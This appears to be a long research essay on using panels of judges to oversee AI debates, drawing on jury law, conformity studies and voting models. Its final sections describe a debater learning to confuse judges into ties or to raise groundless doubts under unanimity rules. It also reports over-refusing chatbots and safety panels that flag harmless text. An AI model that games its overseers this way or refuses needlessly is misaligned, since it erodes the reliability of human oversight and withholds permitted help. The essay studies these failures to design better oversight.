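Discussion lowered b, because groups discounted poor guesses better than a plain average does. It also raised s², because each group settled on its own idea, which made the groups' answers differ more from one another. Averaging the answers of four groups removes most of this extra variance, but with a single group all of it remains. On this evidence, a developer with 15 judges would do better to hold five separate discussions among three people than one among all 15, although nobody has tried this with AI debates.

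The effect of discussion also depends on the kind of answer required. Someone who thinks the Eiffel Tower is 1,000 metres high can be persuaded to lower the estimate to 500 and be much less wrong. A debate judge choosing between two statements can't give a partly corrected answer. If discussion lowers her confidence in the false statement from 90% to 60%, her judgment has improved a lot, but she still votes for that statement.

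The two groups also differed in how much their members could tell each other. Members of the Buenos Aires crowd knew different things, and nobody was trying to mislead them. The debate judges had all just read the same text, in which two systems had already made their best case for opposing sides, so they had little to tell each other unless one of them noticed a flaw that the others had missed.

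*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) repeats the crowd design with AI models in groups of three, and finds that discussion reduced error on numerical estimates and on ratings of research papers. The rating task is closer to judging a debate, because the ratings were compared with human reviewers' verdicts. Across 600 groups, the agreed rating was closer to the reviewers' verdict than the average of the group's three opening ratings was. The improvement was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, but it suggests asking debate judges for a probability instead of a yes or no, so that their answers can show partial progress from discussion.

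Discussion is also more likely to help when judges are looking for faults and one of them finds one. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) compares ways to combine AI jurors' assessments of another model's reasoning. Under majority vote, the panels caught only 38% to 63% of the cases they should have flagged, because a fault that one juror spotted didn't count unless others had spotted it too. Accepting every juror's objections caught more cases but also let in false objections. A moderated discussion could drop false objections in noisy panels and recover missed ones in others. In the patch case, discussion lets the programmer who reads the code point to the dangerous line so that her colleagues can check it, whereas a majority vote without discussion would just record her as one of the dissenters.

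### What panels of AI judges reveal about conformity

Carro and colleagues also ran panels of three or seven AI judges, whose beliefs they could control. Most of these panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, each instructed to hold either the true or the false general belief. Each debate went to two panels, one in which judges with the true belief had a majority of one and another in which judges with the false belief did. The judges gave a verdict after reading the debate and then discussed the case over three rounds.

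In panels of three, judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answer during discussion 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. In the panels without a consensus rule, minority judges who held the correct answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while those who held a wrong answer switched to the correct one 17.7% of the time. The gap between those two rates is too uncertain to show that wrong answers were more persuasive, but correct answers had no visible advantage.

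Average accuracy barely changed during these discussions, going from 50.5% to 50.0%, but it changed a lot within each group. True believers fell from 97.1% to 84.7%, while false believers rose from 3.9% to 15.3%. Moves towards the majority cancelled out because half the panels had a majority on the right side and half on the wrong side. In an actual oversight process, they would cancel only by coincidence. Like voting, this kind of discussion helps when most judges start out right and hurts when most start out wrong.

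A consensus rule lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, or 19 fewer correct verdicts among 386 panels. But about 16 panels never agreed, and Carro and colleagues counted each of those as wrong, so deadlocks could account for most of the drop. Deadlocks are much less dangerous than confident mistakes because whoever runs the panel can see them. Accuracy fell most in panels where most judges believed the correct answer, from 92.6% to 81.9%.

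With majority voting, panels of seven judges were right 56.3% of the time after the debate and panels of three 53.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. This result tells us little about larger juries, because the design gave false believers the majority in half the panels of either size, and individual judges were right about half the time, a level of accuracy at which adding judges gives no benefit under Condorcet's theorem. A four-to-three majority is also proportionally narrower than a two-to-one majority.

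Confidence was a poor guide to which AI judges to trust. Other things equal, judges were about 10 points more confident in answers that agreed with their assigned belief, but only 3.5 points more confident in correct answers. Judges assigned a false belief were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. Weighting votes by confidence would favour these judges' errors, even if it helps slightly with people.

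Discussion clearly helped only the diverse panels of seven, whose members came from five models and were given different demographic profiles in their instructions. Their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels of seven identical judges fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In the diverse panels, dissenters who were wrong switched to the majority's answer more often (27.8%) than dissenters who were right (11.1%).

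Carro and colleagues acknowledge that they changed the models and the personas together, so either could be responsible. The diverse judges were also more accurate to begin with, partly because some of the models did not adopt the false belief they had been given. Even in diverse panels of seven where most members were supposed to hold the false belief, 53.3% of individual answers were right after the debate. With more correct answers at the start, conformity alone would raise accuracy during discussion. No one tested voting in the diverse panels. If seven judges were each right 58.3% of the time and made errors independently, their majority vote would be right about 67.6% of the time. Real models share errors, but a vote might still have done as well as the discussion with less computation.

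The experiment has other limits that apply to all the AI panels. The judges had instructions to answer from an assigned point of view but also to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough, so some who seemed stubborn may have been following instructions. Several of the judges were not much weaker than the debaters. The questions depended on unfamiliar facts and didn't involve the long chains of reasoning that make oversight hard. No specialists checked the statements.

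#### Other panels and other pressures

Debate did not reliably help individual AI judges, which limits what a vote among them can achieve. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that adding a critic helped in three of five pairings of a weaker judge with a stronger model. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairings, judges checked less after hearing the critic and treated its objection as evidence in itself. If every judge on a panel does this, their votes all rely on the same critic and are not independent. Five pairings are too few to establish the rule, but developers can measure whether both conditions hold before setting up a panel.

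Other comparisons of AI judges show little gain from voting and even less from discussion. *SLMJury* (2026) reports on all ten three-judge panels that can be formed from its five best small models. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, against 89.55% for the best single judge. Every discussion scored 0.69 to 3.29 points below its strongest member. The good judges mostly made the same mistakes, and in discussion the weaker ones could talk the strongest out of a correct answer. Kohli likewise found that judges beyond the fifth added almost nothing.

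A discussion can also strengthen biases that each judge already has. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) paired an AI judge with a critic they encouraged to disagree. They measured how often the judge gave the same verdict after a change that shouldn't matter, such as swapping the order of the two answers. One judge was consistent 77% of the time on its own. After one exchange with a copy of itself, this fell to 70%, and with a different model as critic, it fell to 59%. Consistency recovered little in later rounds. It fell by a similar amount when the change was to make one answer longer, or to add that most people preferred it.

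Some of that may be instability, because a judge under pressure from a contrary critic could flip more often in both directions without favouring either position. Ma and colleagues had better results with a meta-judge, a model that reads several independent verdicts and picks one or writes its own. Its bias was about the same as a single judge's when it picked a verdict, and lower when it wrote its own. In this setup the first judges never see each other's answers, so they can't defer to each other.

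Judges can conform without discussion. In Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments, which *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) uses as its human baseline, people went along with the group on about 32% of the trials in which it was unanimously wrong. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, tested how such pressure affects a vote. Six AI models decided whether pieces of text were unsafe, first alone and then after reading a message in which six invented colleagues all gave the wrong answer. In a control version, the colleagues abstained.

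When the colleagues abstained, voting reduced false alarms: the average model wrongly flagged 56.5% of harmless texts, and the majority vote of the six models flagged 43.0%. When the colleagues called the text unsafe, the average model flagged 87.5% of harmless texts and the majority vote flagged all of them in all six datasets, including a question about how to gut a fish. Four of the six models, enough for a majority, went along with an "unsafe" verdict almost every time. On average, the models went along with "unsafe" verdicts 75% of the time and "safe" verdicts only 17% of the time, so the panel missed few additional harmful texts.

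When the six models judged the texts alone, before any message, their majority flagged only 21.6% of the harmless ones. The message then raised the models' individual error rates, and Hu and Qu show that, at those rates, even independent errors would have produced the same majority result. Mixing models from different developers did not prevent this, because most of them responded to the message in the same way. Whoever runs a panel can keep the first vote by collecting it before the judges see a summary, a tally or each other's opinions, and can then compare it with the vote after discussion.

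## How legal juries handle disagreement

Courts have long had jurors discuss a case and then vote on it, which combines the two methods that the AI experiments compared. Courts also have to settle how many jurors must agree for a verdict to count, and what happens if too few do. Some require a unanimous verdict, while others accept a supermajority, such as ten of twelve, or a simple majority.

### The rules in use

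The United States requires a unanimous verdict to convict anyone of a serious crime. The Equal Justice Initiative's *Supreme Court Holds Jury Verdicts Must Be Unanimous in Criminal Cases* (2020) reports that before 2020, a single vote to acquit could block a conviction in federal court and in 48 states, but Louisiana and Oregon let ten jurors convict. Louisiana convicted Evangelisto Ramos on a 10–2 vote and sentenced him to life without parole. In April 2020 the Supreme Court ruled for him 6–3. It held that the constitutional right to a jury trial requires a unanimous verdict to convict someone of a serious crime in state courts too, according to SCOTUSblog's *Ramos v. Louisiana*.

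Crown Court juries in England and Wales must first try to reach a unanimous verdict. Under the Juries Act 1974, the judge can accept a verdict on which ten of the twelve jurors agree only after the jury has deliberated for at least two hours, or longer if the case is complex. If that verdict is guilty, the foreman must state in open court how many jurors dissented.

Scottish criminal juries have 15 members. Until the end of 2025, eight votes were enough to convict, and jurors could choose between guilty, not guilty and "not proven". Not proven was an acquittal with the same legal effect as not guilty, and the law never defined the difference. The Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict* explains that trials from 1 January 2026 no longer have the not proven verdict and that a conviction now takes two-thirds of the jury, or ten votes. A jury with fewer than ten votes for guilty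 acquits, so Scotland has no deadlocked juries. The Law Society of Scotland's *New laws send criminal justice system into uncharted waters* (2025) warned that the changes were untested, and in June 2026 the WS Society's *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025* (2026) noted that nobody had yet fully assessed their effects.

The same division of opinion can therefore have different results. If two-thirds of the jurors want to convict, a Scottish jury now convicts by 10–5, but an English or American jury is split 8–4 and hung, meaning it has failed to reach a verdict.

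### After a deadlock

When a jury cannot agree, the judge usually tells it to keep deliberating. *Are Hung Juries A Problem?* (Hannaford-Agor, Hans and colleagues, 2002), a study for the National Center for State Courts, covered 382 felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC, using questionnaires from judges, lawyers and 3,497 jurors. The jury reported trouble agreeing in 65 of the trials, and the judge sent it back to deliberate in 58 of those.

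Some judges add an Allen charge, named after a Supreme Court case of 1896. The judge tells jurors that nobody should simply give in, but that those in the minority should reconsider because most of the jury disagrees with them. Of the juries in difficulty, ten of the twenty that heard a charge of this kind reached a verdict on every count, and eight of the sixteen that got no help reached a verdict. The judges chose which juries heard the charge, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the charge works. A judge who gives the charge also asks jurors to consider how many people disagree with them rather than why, much like the message from six invented colleagues that swayed Hu and Qu's AI judges.

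Since 1995, Arizona has let deadlocked juries tell the judge and lawyers which issues still divide them, so that the court can address those issues, for example by returning to the evidence. Judges who used the procedure reported that it helped a good share of these juries reach verdicts. Hannaford-Agor and colleagues found only four cases that a judge had reopened, all in Los Angeles and all for further argument by the lawyers. All four juries still hung on at least one charge.

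If the jury remains stuck, the judge declares a mistrial. Legally, it is as if the trial had never happened, and the prosecution may start again with a new jury. Of 453 hung juries in nine counties, only 32% led to a second jury trial, while another 32% led to a guilty plea and 22% to dismissal of the case. The second juries convicted 69% of the time, acquitted 19% of the time and hung again 8% of the time, which is close to the rates for juries in general. The first deadlock may still have been informative, because the lawyers had seen how the jury reacted, and the cases that went to a second jury may have been the stronger ones.

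### How far the first vote decides the verdict

In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel ran the first large study of American juries. They interviewed jurors from 225 trials to reconstruct the first ballot, and found that the side with a majority on that ballot won more than 90% of the time. They concluded that deliberation did little to change the outcome. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) counts the first-ballot result among the most widely replicated findings in jury research.

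Hannaford-Agor and colleagues asked their jurors about first votes as well. Their counts give the following rates of deadlock:

| First vote | Juries | Hung on at least one charge |
|---|---|---|
| Large majority (83% or more) | 174 | 2.9% |
| Small majority (64–82%) | 99 | 16.2% |
| Close to even (50–63%) | 54 | 14.8% |

Juries were unlikely to deadlock after a lopsided first vote, but those with a small majority deadlocked about as often as those that were almost evenly divided. *A Jury of One*, a later analysis of the same trials by Waters and Hans, reports that juries convicted 89% of the time when a substantial majority, such as eight of twelve, first voted to convict, and acquitted 87% of the time when a majority of that size first voted to acquit.

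These figures are compatible with useful discussion. Strong evidence would persuade most jurors before the first vote and most of the others later, so the first majority would usually win even if every later change of mind came from a good argument. Jurors may also have influenced one another before they voted. About a quarter of those in the four courts said they changed their minds during deliberation, and a fifth had not leaned either way until then. *The Hung Jury*, by Hans, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, recounts that the minority reversed the first majority in roughly one case in ten in Kalven and Zeisel's data.

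### Who holds out and who gives in

Only 42% of the hung juries in the four courts ended with one or two holdouts, the same percentage Kalven and Zeisel had found. Most hung juries therefore didn't fit the popular picture of one stubborn person defying eleven reasonable ones. Kalven and Zeisel also noticed that juries with one or two holdouts at the end had usually started with a larger minority, so a dissenter seemed to need support at first to be able to hold out alone later.

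This may be why juries of twelve hang more often than juries of six, a difference found in a meta-analysis by Michael Saks and Mollie Marti that Hannaford-Agor and colleagues cite. If one potential juror in six would dissent, a jury of twelve has at least two dissenters 62% of the time, and a jury of six only 26%. A dissenter on a panel of five AI judges would be alone more often than on either jury.

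Jury verdicts don't reveal most dissenters. After each trial, the researchers asked jurors what they would have decided as a jury of one. By Waters and Hans's most cautious measure, 38% of juries had at least one member whose own verdict differed from the jury's, and by their broadest measure, 54% did. The question was ambiguous, since some jurors may have answered with the view they held before deliberating, or with what they would have done if free to ignore the judge's instructions. But even if many jurors misread the question, a unanimous verdict doesn't guarantee that all twelve were convinced.

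Waters and Hans identified 351 dissenters by the cautious measure, and 269 of them had gone along with the others. Of the 167 who privately favoured acquittal when most of the jury wanted to convict, 35% held out and hung the jury, compared with 12.5% of the 184 who favoured conviction when most wanted to acquit. The burden of proof may explain the difference. A juror who thinks the defendant is probably guilty can accept that her colleagues' doubts are reasonable, while a juror who has doubts himself is instructed to acquit.

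Jurors who gave in were less certain of their first vote than those who held out, and more likely to say they had too little time to express their views. The holdouts found the police less believable. The two groups generally did not differ by race, sex, education or age, although among jurors who favoured acquittal, Hispanic jurors were somewhat more likely than white jurors to hold out.

Hannaford-Agor and colleagues also examined why each of the 46 hung juries had failed to agree. The most common main reason was weak evidence, and others were doubts about the police, the complexity of the case and a discussion that had gone badly. Concern that the law itself was unfair played some part in about a quarter of these cases but was the only reason in just three of them. Most of the splits were therefore at least partly about what had happened, and very few were purely value disagreements. Kalven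 and Zeisel found a similar pattern in judges' reports, with juries hanging in 10% of the cases that the judge considered close but only 2% of those where the evidence was clear and easy to follow.

### When the majority can stop listening

Requiring fewer votes for a verdict should reduce deadlocks. In the NCSC data, final votes were available for 43 hung juries, and in 18 of them no more than two jurors were holding out. A ten-vote rule would have produced a verdict in those 18 if the jurors had otherwise behaved the same way.

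There is little evidence from states that allowed non-unanimous verdicts. In Kalven and Zeisel's sample, 5.6% of juries hung where the law required unanimity, compared with 3.1% in Louisiana and Oregon, where it did not. Justice Powell cited this difference in 1972, when the Supreme Court upheld both states' rules. But the sample included only 64 trials from the two states, so the 3.1% figure represents just two hung juries.

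Justice Douglas's dissent used the same study to argue that a lower threshold favours the prosecution. One to three jurors held out against conviction in 44% of hung juries, and against acquittal in only 12%. Allowing nine jurors to decide, as Louisiana then did, would turn most of those deadlocks into convictions. His figures came from only 48 hung juries, but the reasoning holds wherever majorities tend to favour one side.

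Jurors probably also behave differently under different decision rules. Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington compared mock juries under different rules in *Inside the Jury* (1983). According to Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, juries that didn't need unanimity deliberated for less time and often stopped once they had enough votes. They were also more likely to begin with a public ballot and then sort the evidence by which verdict it supported. Juries that had to be unanimous voted later and more often tried to work out together what had happened.

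An early ballot did not help juries agree. Hastie and his colleagues found that mock juries deadlocked more often when they organised their discussion around verdicts, and hung juries in the four courts also reported voting earlier than juries that reached a verdict. In the real trials, though, the disagreement may have come first and led juries to vote sooner.

A larger experiment casts some doubt on how much requiring unanimity improves the discussion. In the Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research*, 969 people formed 64 mock juries in 2018, watched an hour-long film of a rape or assault trial, and deliberated for up to 90 minutes. The juries had 12 or 15 members and needed either unanimity or a simple majority, and half could return a not proven verdict. Juries that needed unanimity talked for substantially longer, and their members were a little more likely to feel they had influenced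 the decision. But they discussed no more issues in the evidence and were no more accurate about the law.

Requiring unanimity made jurors more likely to switch sides, and since 51 of the 64 juries began with a majority for acquittal, it left fewer jurors in favour of conviction. Switching towards conviction was much harder. Among the juries that needed unanimity, five of the six that started with a majority for guilty hung, compared with one of the 25 that started with a majority for acquittal.

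Of the 32 juries that could return a verdict of not proven, 26 acquitted, and 24 of those chose it. Jurors often described it as the verdict for someone who was probably guilty but whose guilt the prosecution had not proved. Having the option made individual jurors less likely to favour a guilty verdict even before they had talked to each other, so it changed opinions as well as offering a compromise.

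None of these rules produced a statistically significant difference in the juries' verdicts, but an experiment with only 64 juries would detect only a large effect. Both films were also deliberately balanced, so the results are weak evidence about one-sided cases. Some researchers doubt that mock juries are a good guide to real jurors' attitudes at all. Scottish Legal News' *New research finds jurors do not subscribe to rape myths* describes work at University College London that raises this doubt.

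It is even harder to establish whether unanimity makes verdicts more accurate, because courts have no independent way to check which verdicts are correct. Kalven and Zeisel asked trial judges what they would have decided. The judge and jury agreed in 78% of cases, and the jury was more lenient in 19% and harsher in 3%. But a jury that is more lenient than the judge may be applying the standard of proof more strictly, not making a mistake. Hannaford-Agor and colleagues summarise a theoretical argument by William Neilson and Harold Winter that some verdicts will be wrong if divided juries are forced to reach them, so the cost of retrials has to be weighed against the harm from those errors.

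### Can unanimity convict more innocent people?

Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in 1998 that requiring a unanimous verdict can make juries more likely to convict an innocent defendant, even though it lets a single doubtful juror prevent a conviction. Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2007) explains their reasoning. A juror who wants the right outcome should consider only the situations in which her vote changes it. Under unanimity, her vote to acquit changes the outcome only if everyone else has voted to convict. If the other jurors all have information that she lacks, their votes are strong evidence of guilt, and she may do better to vote to convict even though her own information points to innocence.

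This can backfire. Suppose that each of twelve jurors privately sees one clue, which points to the correct verdict 80% of the time. Guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, and jurors want to convict only if they are at least 90% sure. If conviction requires a unanimous vote and everyone follows their own clue, the jury almost never convicts an innocent person, but it convicts a guilty one only 0.8¹² = 6.9% of the time.

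Suppose a juror's clue points to innocence. Her vote matters only if the other eleven clues all point to guilt. In that case, each of those eleven multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and her own divides them by 4, so the odds are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. She should vote to convict. But if all jurors reasoned this way and always voted to convict, their votes would carry no information, and she would have no reason to defer to them.

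The stable pattern lies between these extremes. Jurors with a guilty clue always vote to convict, and those with an innocent clue do so with some probability σ. A juror's overall chance of voting to convict is then

a = 0.8 + 0.2σ if the defendant is guilty, and

b = 0.2 + 0.8σ if the defendant is innocent.

The value of σ has to leave a juror with an innocent clue indifferent. If the other eleven have voted to convict, she must be exactly 90% sure of guilt, which means odds of 9 to 1:

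(a/b)¹¹ × 1/4 = 9.

The solution is σ ≈ 0.58. The jury now convicts 34.5% of guilty defendants (a¹²) and 0.69% of innocent ones (b¹²).

If seven votes are enough to convict, the same jurors have no reason to vote against their clues. A juror's vote matters only when the other eleven are split 6–5 for conviction. If her own clue points to innocence, the clues are split 6–6 and she is only 50% sure of guilt. If it points to guilt, they are split 7–5 and she is 94% sure. Everyone therefore follows their own clue, and the jury convicts 98.1% of the guilty and 0.39% of the innocent. A jury that must be unanimous convicts fewer of the guilty and more of the innocent. Adding jurors doesn't help, since with 24 it convicts 0.77% of innocent defendants.

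Feddersen described the work as an abstract mathematical model, not a claim about how people actually reason, and did not recommend abolishing unanimity. Kellogg Insight mentions preliminary experiments that supported the model's predictions. The model's main omission, which he also pointed out, is discussion among jurors. If the twelve jurors in the example told each other their clues, they would all want to convict whenever at least seven clues pointed to guilt, and unanimity would give the same verdicts as a simple majority. This requires jurors to share the same standard of proof and report their clues honestly. A juror who wants to be 99% sure before convicting might be less open with jurors who are content with 90%.

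The calculation also treats every failure to convict as an acquittal. In an American court, a lone holdout usually leads to a mistrial and perhaps a retrial with another jury, so voting against the majority is less final than in the model.

When a panel judges an AI debate, the weakest assumption is that each person has separate information, because the judges have all read the same transcript. If the transcript has misled most of them, a judge who defers to the majority adds her vote to their error.

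### The vote that tips the panel

People may also change their votes just because they want the group to reach a decision. Davenport and Winet (2022), in *Pivotal voting*, examined 1,960 jury outcomes from 1,044 Louisiana trials between 2011 and 2016, when ten votes out of twelve were enough to convict. Exactly ten jurors voted to convict in 17% of the outcomes, while exactly nine, one short of a conviction, did so in fewer than 1%. If jurors had only been under pressure to conform, one would expect juries to move on to twelve votes rather than stop so often at ten.

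But a jury can stop deliberating only once ten jurors agree, and that alone would make votes bunch at ten, even if every juror who switched had been honestly persuaded. Davenport and Winet acknowledge that differences in evidence or in the make-up of juries could also explain the pattern. They had records of individual votes for only about half of the outcomes from twelve-person juries, and could not directly check whether those were typical.

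Their experiments are better evidence because they varied only the threshold. In one, 261 people each joined a group of four to decide whether to fine a player who had kept 80 cents of a dollar and given away 20. Each participant learned that the other three had voted 2–1 for the fine. When a decision required three votes, the participant could still settle the matter, and 60.0% voted to punish. When it required all four, the group could no longer agree, and 40.5% voted to punish. In both versions, another group would take over if this one failed to decide.

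A second experiment, with 1,633 participants, used groups of twelve. Of those whose vote could tip the group into punishing the player, 60.2% voted to punish, compared with 47.3% of the others. Those with the deciding vote also came to believe that the player deserved punishment more, rating this at 4.17 on a seven-point scale against 3.70 for the others. Ratings given before participants saw any votes showed no such difference. Everyone knew exactly what the player had done, so Feddersen and Pesendorfer's reason for deferring to colleagues, that they know something you don't, cannot explain the result.

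Blame may be part of the explanation. Davenport and Winet described juries to another 505 people. These readers held a juror who blocked a verdict more responsible for the outcome than one who completed it. The gap was about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale under a majority rule and 1.8 points under a unanimity rule.

The effect did not appear when the deciding vote would let the player off: 74.2% voted for leniency with the deciding vote and 73.4% without it. In a trivia game with prizes for correct answers, however, Davenport and Winet found the effect whichever answer the deciding vote favoured. The trivia game is closer to judging which of two debaters is right, so a panel of AI judges could be vulnerable in both directions. Davenport and Winet suggest hiding the votes and having people commit to their own votes. An AI panel could do this easily, since its members don't need to know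 the running count or whether theirs is the deciding vote.

### From jurors to judges of AI

Whoever runs a panel can also borrow the post-trial question and ask each judge privately what she would have decided alone. This would take little effort and would reveal dissent that a consensus hides. The research on deliberation suggests delaying any open ballot until the judges have gone through the evidence together, even if they have already given their verdicts in private.

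The voting thresholds themselves are harder to carry over. A jury decides one case and then disbands. Trial lawyers learn what persuades jurors, but they do so over a career, while a training process can put an AI system in front of its judges, or a model of them, an enormous number of times. Suppose the company with the patch requires more than three of its five judges before it accepts that the code is safe. The table gives the expected reward for the debater that argues for "safe", if judges vote independently:

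| Share of judges convinced | Three of five | Four of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.058 | 0.007 | 0.0003 |
| 60% | 0.683 | 0.337 | 0.078 |
| 90% | 0.991 | 0.919 | 0.590 |

A misleading argument that convinces 60% of judges does well under a simple majority but badly under unanimity. Unanimity also gives the debater a reason to answer the last sceptics. Raising the share of judges it convinces from 90% to 95% adds 0.18 to its reward under unanimity, but less than 0.01 under a simple majority. In the patch case, the debater would have to answer the two programmers who distrust long lists of passed tests.

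If a patch is released only when all five judges vote that it is safe, the debater arguing for "unsafe" needs to convince only one of them. A baseless objection that has a 20% chance of convincing each judge independently wins 5.8% of the time under a simple majority and 67% of the time under unanimity. Training a debater to win under unanimity would therefore make it very good at raising groundless doubts.

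Criminal courts accept this imbalance on purpose. They require proof beyond reasonable doubt because they consider it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. A company can make the same choice about a single release if it considers a bad patch much worse than a delay. If the rule were used as a training reward, however, it would apply to every case, including those where a false alarm does as much harm as a missed danger. When two debaters offer different answers to a question, it may also be unclear which one should have to convince everyone.

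## Withholding a verdict when judges split

A panel that needs four votes out of five for a verdict also needs a rule for cases in which neither side gets four. Courts acquit or declare a mistrial. An oversight protocol can withhold a verdict, and the effect depends on what the verdict was for. If people were comparing two outputs to produce training data, the developer leaves that comparison out of the reward model's training data. If two AI systems were debating, the developer scores the debate as a tie, for example by giving each side 0 where a win is worth +1 and a loss −1. If an AI system proposed an action, such as releasing a patch, nobody carries it out.

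### Accuracy and coverage

Abstaining makes the remaining verdicts more accurate but leaves some cases undecided. If five independent judges are each right 70% of the time, four or five of them are right in 52.8% of cases, and four or five are wrong in 3.1%. A panel that rules only on 5–0 or 4–1 votes therefore decides 55.9% of cases and is right in 52.8/55.9 = 94.5% of them. A simple majority decides every case and is right 83.7% of the time.

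Under the stricter rule, the panel gives no verdict when it splits 3–2. Two votes on each side cancel out, so a 3–2 majority is as reliable as a single judge, who is right 70% of the time. Over 1,000 cases, the rule avoids 132 wrong verdicts and loses 309 right ones. If giving no verdict does neither good nor harm, the rule is worth using when a wrong verdict does more than 2.3 times as much harm as a right one does good.

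These figures apply when the judges make mistakes independently of one another. The table also gives results for the earlier trap example, where a fifth of the questions mislead most judges and each judge answers those questions correctly only 20% of the time.

| Panel rules on | Decided, no traps | Right, no traps | Decided, with traps | Right, with traps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any majority | 100% | 83.7% | 100% | 68.1% |
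| 4–1 or 5–0 | 55.9% | 94.5% | 59.6% | 71.1% |
| 5–0 only | 17% | 98.6% | 20% | 66.6% |

When the questions include traps, requiring four of the five judges to agree raises accuracy by only three points, and requiring all five makes the panel less accurate than a simple majority. Judges agree more often on traps than on ordinary questions, so traps, which are 20% of the questions, make up 32% of the unanimous verdicts.

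AI juries can be even more prone to shared errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that in juries made up of copies of one model, the correlation between jurors' errors on one test set was 0.94 to 0.97 for one model family and 0.66 to 0.71 for another. Predictions that assumed independence typically missed the jury's accuracy by 8 or 9 points, while a formula that included the correlation missed it by less than one. By that formula, five jurors who are each right 70% of the time, with a correlation of 0.7, would split 3–2 in only 11% of cases, compared with 44% if their errors were independent. Abstaining in those cases would raise accuracy on the rest only from 70.6% to 72.9%. Mixing model families did not make the errors independent.

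Other panels disagree so often that requiring unanimity would leave most cases without a verdict. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), an AI jury assessed debates between different models, and only 38.3% of its decisions were unanimous. The researchers had no expert verdicts to compare with the jury's, so nobody knows whether the unanimous decisions were better.

### Keeping only confident verdicts

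A developer with one judge per case can abstain whenever the judge is unsure. Carro and colleagues tested this on their human debate judges. Overall, 61.3% of the verdicts were right. Among verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, 74.0% were right. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy to 75.0% but kept only 27.6% of the verdicts.

The discarded verdicts were therefore right about 56% of the time. The filter raised accuracy by 14 points but left 72% of cases without a verdict, while the calculated panel raised it by 11 points and left 44% without one. The comparison is rough because these judges were weaker than the imaginary ones and each ruled alone. The percentages are also consistent with only about 60 confident judges, 45 of them right, so their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 84%.

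A similar filter on confidence helped stronger judges less. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people, many of them from a university debating team, argue about stories that the judge could not read. Judges were right 84% of the time overall and 88% when they were at least 95% confident. Their score depended on the logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, which gave them good reason to report their doubts. A judge who said 50% lost one point, and a judge who gave 95% to the wrong answer lost 4.3. Judges were still overconfident when they were most certain.

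Michael and colleagues hoped that when an argument became too complicated to follow, judges would at least say they were unsure rather than be confidently wrong. That requires judges whose confidence matches their accuracy. Consultancy made Carro and colleagues' judges more confident but no more accurate, so a confidence threshold of 75 would probably have let through many more verdicts that were no better than before.

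### When doing nothing is safe

For decisions about actions, the main argument for abstaining is that inaction usually does little harm. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell argue that an aligned system doesn't need to know the answer to every question, as long as it recognises when the answer depends on a disagreement between people. Before a decision that might be catastrophic, it can wait and gather more data. Inaction may not be the best choice, but it leaves people where they would have been without a powerful AI system.

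They make an exception for a driver whose brakes have failed, who may not know whether to swerve left or right but has to pick one quickly. An AI agent halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new server could be in a similar position. If a split panel stops it there, both servers may be left with incomplete records.

Waiting does some harm even when a decision can be delayed. Irving and colleagues propose waiting for systems that can explain their answers, which they say would preserve most of the value of AI provided the delay is acceptable. Suppose a bad patch would cost the company 100, and a week's delay would cost 20 and settle whether the patch is safe. If five independent judges vote 3–2 for release, there is a 30% chance that they are wrong. Releasing the patch then has an expected cost of 30, so the company should wait. If they vote 4–1, the chance of a mistake falls to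 7.3% and the company should release it. But if attackers are already exploiting the old flaw and a week's delay would cost 40, a 3–2 vote is enough. The number of votes required should therefore depend on how much the company would lose by waiting, and waiting is pointless if nobody uses the time to find out more.

Too much caution can also lead to needless refusals. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 successive versions of a social chatbot. Its developers automatically rejected any new character that failed a required safety rule and sent ambiguous cases to human reviewers. That is a sensible default for a single character, but the model itself became too cautious in versions 5 and 6. Needless refusals rose above 30% in internal conversations, and the developers needed further rounds of training to reduce them.

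Inaction is hardest to defend when the judges disagree about the default itself. Suppose a company requires four of five judges to approve a software patch before release, and two object to its small risk of a data leak. Those two want the patch held back, so the rule gives them a veto. If the company instead required four votes to keep running the unpatched program, the other three could block that, so the result depends on how the company words the question. Abstaining settles a disagreement about values in favour of the status quo, and the company should be able to defend that choice on its merits.

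### Why a tie rewards confusion

In training, debaters can learn to aim for the undecided cases. With rewards of +1 and −1, a debater with a 20% chance of winning expects

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6.

A tie scores 0, which is better than that, so the debater gains by leaving the judges too confused to decide. Even if failing to confuse them meant certain defeat, the attempt would be worth making if it had more than a 40% chance of success.

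Forcing the judges to decide still leaves a losing debater with an incentive to confuse them. If they are confused enough to guess, each debater wins half the time, for an expected payoff that is again 0. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a theoretical analysis, warns that a losing debater may complicate the debate on purpose to make the result more random, as human players do in Go. Rewarding debaters by their share of the votes leaves a similar incentive. Under Kenton and colleagues' scheme, a 4–4 split among the judge's eight sampled verdicts gives each side 0.5, halfway between the payoffs for losing and winning.

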